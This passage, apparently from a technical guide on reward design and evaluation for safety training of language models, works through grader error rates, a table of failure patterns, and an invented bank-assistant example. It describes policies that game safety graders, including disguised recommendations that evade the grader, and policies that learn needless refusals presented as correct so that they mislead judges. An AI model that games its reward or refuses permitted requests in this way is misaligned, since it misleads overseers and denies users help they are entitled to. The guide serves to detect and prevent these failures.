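Developers should also measure error rates on fresh data. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels on 80 per cent of the 15 cases used to tune it but only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. Developers can also use a check from *Know Thy Judge* and measure both error rates again after changing only the style of the responses.

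### Measuring the trained policy on held-out data

During training, the developer should regularly test the policy on prompts it hasn't trained on, using graders not used in the reward. The test should report at least the average score for each reward component, the share of harmless requests that the policy refuses, and the number and severity of violations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a five-level severity scale, from explicit refusal through partial compliance to full compliance, and counts level 3 and above as harmful. The scale measures willingness to comply, not whether the instructions would work, so a developer who cares about real damage should score that separately.

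| Pattern | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The training safety score rises, and so do held-out violations | The policy exploits the safety grader | The grader |
| Violations fall, but refusals of harmless requests rise | False alarms, or too large a reward for refusing | The grader, the failing reward or the helpfulness of refusals |
| Helpfulness rises, and both safety graders find more violations | Help makes up for too much harm | The safety weight or exponent, or add a gate |
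| Violations become rarer but more severe | Mild and severe violations cost the same | Use graded safety scores |
| A secondary score reaches its maximum early while the main one falls | Multi-reward hacking | Make the secondary reward conditional |
| Nothing improves, and many groups have identical rewards | Good responses are too rare | Train on worked examples first |
| Safety scores gather just above the threshold | Extra safety earns nothing | Include safety in the passing reward |

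For the second pattern, the developer can run the safety grader on good answers that the model gave before training. If the grader flags them, the grader is the cause. If it passes them, the combination function probably gives refusals too much reward.

A held-out judge's false alarms can make a policy look much worse than it is. If the judge misses a share m of violations and flags a share f of safe answers, the true violation rate is

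(share flagged − f)/(1 − m − f)

If a judge with the error rates from *SARSteer* flags 16 per cent of responses, the estimated true rate is only about 2.7 per cent. This estimate is very sensitive to f, so people should also read a sample of the flagged responses.

A separate judge isn't always enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model as the standard, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained policies on the smaller judges. When those judges scored answers without reasoning first, the training judge's scores rose while the large model's fell, which is the usual warning sign.

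When the judges reasoned before judging, both scores rose, but the policies had learned to refuse requests needlessly and present the refusals as correct. These refusals misled both the large model and GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. One policy built on an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Developers should therefore count refusals separately from quality scores. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a suitable rule. Its evaluation judge compares each response with a reference answer. It counts a refusal as reward hacking if the reference answer fulfills the request normally, but not if the request is risky.

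### A worked choice for a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank is training an assistant to answer customers' questions. The assistant must never reveal another customer's account details, and it shouldn't recommend particular investments, because that requires a licence. The scores and test results in this example are invented.

No amount of help could justify revealing someone's account. A program can check for this by comparing the details in a response with the customer's own records, so the bank uses a gate for it. Investment advice is a matter of degree, since an explanation can come more or less close to a recommendation. The bank therefore uses a graded score and a product:

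R = −0.2 if the privacy check fails

R = (h + 0.1) × s² otherwise

Here h is helpfulness, clipped to between 0 and 1, and s is the advice grader's safety score. A customer asks whether to move their savings into the bank's technology fund.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the fund and an amount | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Compares the fund's fees and risks with those of a savings account | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
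| Declines, and explains how to book a licensed adviser | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Declines | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

Without the exponent, the recommendation would score 0.20 and beat the bare refusal. With the exponent, even a perfectly helpful answer needs a safety score above 0.37 to beat the refusal and above 0.77 to beat the comparison. Clipping helpfulness keeps these minimums fixed, however high the helpfulness model's raw score is.

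The advice grader needs careful testing. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges translated versions of the same responses and measured how consistent each judge's verdicts were, correcting for chance agreement. Most judges' safety verdicts were less consistent on regulated advice and automated decisions than on violence and crime. On regulated advice and automated decisions, GPT-4o mini, which had also written the responses, gave the same safety verdict in every case, so a grader like it would provide no training signal. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model shouldn't give it, and a grader like that would teach the assistant to refuse.

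The bank's staff label 200 answers that break the advice rule and 400 that don't. The grader misses 20 of the 200 (10 per cent) and wrongly flags 60 of the 400 (15 per cent). If it scores a missed recommendation as fully safe, the recommendation's average reward is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10, or about 0.14, just below the bare refusal's. If false alarms lower the comparison's safety score to 0.5, its average reward is 0.58, still above that of the referral to an adviser. With the product, false alarms would have to reach 33 per cent to reverse that order. With a gate at 0.7 and a failing reward of −1, 18 per cent would be enough, so the product suits this grader better.

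The average miss rate hides a problem. Of the 20 missed violations, 14 are among just 25 answers that present a recommendation as what "a typical customer" would do. The grader therefore passes 56 per cent of these and 3.4 per cent of the other recommendations. The untrained assistant writes the disguised kind in 3 per cent of its responses and the open kind in 10 per cent. With 256 responses per training step, the exposures are

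disguised: 256 × 0.03 × 0.56 = 4.3

open: 256 × 0.10 × 0.034 = 0.9

The disguised kind is rarer, but training is more likely to reinforce it because its average reward is 0.58, more than the referral gets. The bank retrains the grader on more examples of this kind, and the grader's miss rate on such answers falls to 8 per cent. The bank also checks that good answers are common enough. On ordinary questions about investments, 20 per cent of samples are safe and useful, so only 2.8 per cent of groups of sixteen contain no such answer.

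During training, staff grade answers to 500 borderline questions and 1,000 harmless ones that the assistant hasn't seen before.

| Measure | Before | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score from the training grader | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Borderline answers that break the advice rule | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| Average severity of those violations, from 3 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 5% | 5% |

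Between steps 200 and 400, the training grader's scores improve while violations become more common and more severe. The rise from 5 to 9 per cent is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Refusals hardly change, which suggests that the assistant has found another weakness in the grader. Raising the exponent on safety wouldn't help, because the grader already scores these answers as safe. The bank goes back to the version from step 200, has staff label the highest-scoring violations and adds them to the grader's training data.

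Staff also make 3,000 attempts to obtain another customer's details, and none succeeds. This shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true success rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If customers or criminals make 50,000 such attempts a month, as many as 50 could still succeed. The bank therefore runs the privacy program on every answer before the customer sees it, as well as using it in training.
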